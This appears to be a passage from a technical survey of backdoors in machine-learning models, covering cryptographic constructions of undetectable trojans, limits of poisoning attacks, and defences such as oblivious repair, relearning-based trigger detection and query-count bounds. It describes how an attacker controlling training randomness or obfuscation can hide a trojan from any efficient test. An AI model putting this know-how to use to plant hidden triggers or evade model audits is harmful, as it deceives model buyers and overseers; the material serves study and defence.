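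Telling the attacker's hidden weights from untampered ones is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. Earlier work showed that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem being hard. Trigger inversion searches for patterns like s, which change the answer on nearly every input. But an efficient method that reliably found s would also solve those lattice problems.

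The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A training service could therefore prove to its customer that it ran the right algorithm on the right data and still deliver a model with a trojan. To prevent this, the customer could supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the service.

Unlike the signature trojan, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who sees the same picture with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get s, then add s to any other picture.

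The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, which turn negative numbers into zero. Its proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. Researchers have linked the difficulty of this problem to that of finding a hidden group of nodes that are all connected to each other in a large random graph.

### Obfuscated networks

The 2022 paper left open whether a trojan in a naturally trained model could be both white-box undetectable and impossible to copy. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues proved in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) that it can be both if developers obfuscate their networks before releasing them.

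Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its methods or private training data. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs that behave identically. Kalavasis and colleagues adapt it to neural networks by converting a network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscating the circuit and converting the result back into a network.

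Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the honest developer trains a network by any method, obfuscates it and releases the result. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can release a trojaned network that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest developer's, even by inspecting all the weights. Cryptographers have built candidate obfuscators whose security rests on well-studied assumptions, but Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical.

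The theorem compares one obfuscated network with another. It doesn't apply to a buyer who insists on an ordinary, unobfuscated network.

| Construction | Models covered | What the tester sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine neurons | All the weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
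| Random ReLU neurons | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | All the weights and training data | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |
| Obfuscation | Any network obfuscated before release | All the weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |

### Do the proofs cover ordinary poisoning?

These constructions require control of the model itself or of the random numbers used in training, so none of them is a poisoning attack. Of the three attackers in the opening section, only the training service and the supplier of a finished model could use them.

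The white-box result for random features also doesn't cover a network like ResNet-18, whose layers all change during training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether a trojan in the random starting weights would survive that training.

They also suggest that poisoning probably can't produce an undetectable trojan, citing the success of spectral signatures. This evidence is now weak, because spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images in Yang and colleagues' checkerboard attack. Kaneko (2026) gives a stronger argument in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proving that one kind of cryptographic protection is impossible for trojans that come from poisoned labels.

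Kaneko considers the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, such as "the picture has a yellow square". In dirty-label poisoning, the network learns this rule only from examples the attacker labelled according to it. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that follows the rule about as well. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from those examples, it was also too hard for the attacker's network, so the trojan won't work.

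Kaneko tested this with two secret rules, using language models that were given lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The first rule depended on the number in one position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85% to 93%. The second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Neither the attackers' nor the defenders' models did better than chance on new examples of this rule, although the attackers' models memorised most of their training examples.

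The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone checking a downloaded model usually lacks. It is about working out the trigger rule, and doesn't show that a defender can tell whether a model has a trojan. It also doesn't cover attacks that adjust the poisoned pictures to suit the trigger, such as Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack. Kaneko reports that no known poisoning attack has used such adjustments to obtain cryptographic protection.

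### Removing a trojan without detecting it

A defender might be able to remove a trojan even if no test can find it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their method estimates the right output for a suspicious input without running the model on it. Suppose the right output is a number that depends linearly on the input, and an attacker may have chosen the input x*. The defender picks two other points on a straight line through x*, so that each point on its own looks like a random ordinary input. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so both outputs are probably good, and the defender can extend the line to x*. If the model outputs 7 at a distance of 3 from x* and 11 at a distance of 5 in the same direction, the output at x* should be 1, even though a trojaned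 model might output 50 there. Repeating this with new points and taking the median protects against an occasional bad output.

This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input. But to guarantee an answer within δ of the right one, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the model's error would have to be about 61,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the answer. A refined version loosens this requirement if the noise in the true labels is not malicious, and another version handles polynomials.

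Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show how to clean a whole model when the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, meaning a sum of simple patterns that each have a substantial weight. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs are examples. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain the same heavy patterns, so the defender can use the suspect model to find them, then re-estimate their weights from trusted data. The repaired model barely depends on which accurate model the attacker supplied, which is how the paper defines a secure repair.

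All these guarantees require that the defender knows how the inputs are distributed and that the true labels are close to a function of the right kind. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a few labelled examples, but usually has to assume that the other conditions hold. Photographs are a poor fit because nobody can describe exactly how natural images are distributed, and a linear function of the pixels classifies them badly. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

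The 2022 paper proposed a method that is easier to apply to pictures, which averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. This neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise, if the true answers vary smoothly with the input. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. An attacker who targets one picture can also corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs, including the noisy copies.

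### Defence and learnability

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether a particular input is a trigger. They define it as a game about a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
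3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function f* from F that gives a different answer from f on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is.

The class is defendable if the defender can win with high probability against every attacker. The trigger must be chosen at random, because if the attacker could pick it, the honest and trojaned functions could swap roles and the defender could not tell them apart.

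With unlimited computing time, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

The symbol Θ omits a constant factor. VC(F) is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is and determines how many examples a learner needs. The defender therefore wins reliably if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). Large neural networks can have VC dimensions in the millions. For a dimension of 10 million, this condition requires the trojan to affect far fewer than one input in 10 million.

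The defender can win by relearning the function. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains many new functions on small samples of them, and takes a vote of the new functions' outputs on the input in question. Few of the samples contain an input that the trojan affects, so the vote usually gives the answer the function would give without the trojan. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably a trigger.

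The general version of this strategy takes exponential time, but it becomes efficient for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues constructed a class that a defender can protect efficiently but no algorithm can learn efficiently, although their construction assumes a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function.

Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being faster than learning. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million. A trojan that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf in either the honest or the trojaned tree, and random inputs rarely reach deep leaves in an honest tree of moderate size. The defender can therefore run the tree once on an input and reject the input if it reaches a leaf that is too deep.

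Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, roughly programs of moderate size, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The trojaned version contains an altered key that works everywhere except at x*, plus a special case that gives the wrong answer there. Obfuscation hides the special case, and without the full key the defender can't tell that the answer is wrong. Neural networks can compute anything these circuits can, so the result also rules out an efficient defence that works for all neural networks, but it doesn't show that a network trained on photographs would be hard to defend.

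### How many queries does recovery take?

These hardness results assume a limit on how much the defender can compute. Hwang and Seok removed that limit and counted only queries to the model. In the two families of models described earlier, the triggers work equally well, but recovering them takes very different numbers of queries. They proved that this gap keeps growing as the number of possible models, H, increases. Recovery takes log₂(2H/3) queries in the easy family and H/3 − 1 in the hard one. For 3,072 models, that is 11 queries against 1,023.

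In the easy family, each useful query rules out half of the main group of remaining models, whatever the answer. In the hard family, the defender can get a run of answers that each rule out only one model from a large subgroup. The hard family still needs more queries if the defender is allowed to fail with some fixed probability. But if the defender learns only whether the model gave the target label, not which wrong label it gave, both families need H − 1 queries.

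The theorem does not show that detecting ordinary trojans takes many queries. The defender in this setting knows the target label and every candidate trigger, and Hwang and Seok designed the wrong labels to be unhelpful.

They also give a more encouraging bound for trojans that many patterns can set off. Suppose 1% of a defender's candidate patterns set off the trojan at least 80% of the time, and the rest do so at most 20% of the time. By their formula, a defender who tests 369 random candidates on 58 pictures each, about 21,000 queries in total, has at least a 95% probability of finding a pattern that works.

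### Why detectors still catch most trojans

HTell found 99% of the trojaned networks in its main test, which is consistent with the proofs of undetectability. The proofs show that an attacker can build some trojans that no efficient test will find. HTell's test networks contained trojans from known attacks, and most trojans that come up can be easy to detect even if the worst case is hard.

Ordinary training on poisoned data doesn't hide the trojan, so it often leaves the traces that detectors look for. An attacker can change the training to suppress a particular trace, as Tan and Shokri did, but this only defeats tests that depend on that trace. In the cryptographic constructions, any efficient test that detected the trojan would also break the cryptographic assumption they rely on.

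Nobody has proved that the poisoning attacks in the earlier sections are undetectable. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard escaped many detectors, but a defender who suspected it could add a faint checkerboard to some clean pictures and see whether the model gave them all the same label.

The value of a clean scan as evidence therefore depends on who could have tampered with the model. If an attacker could only have poisoned the training images, a clean result from a scan that catches most poisoning attacks is useful evidence that the model is safe. The same result is weaker evidence when the model came from an untrusted supplier, who could have added a signature check that no amount of testing with images would reveal.
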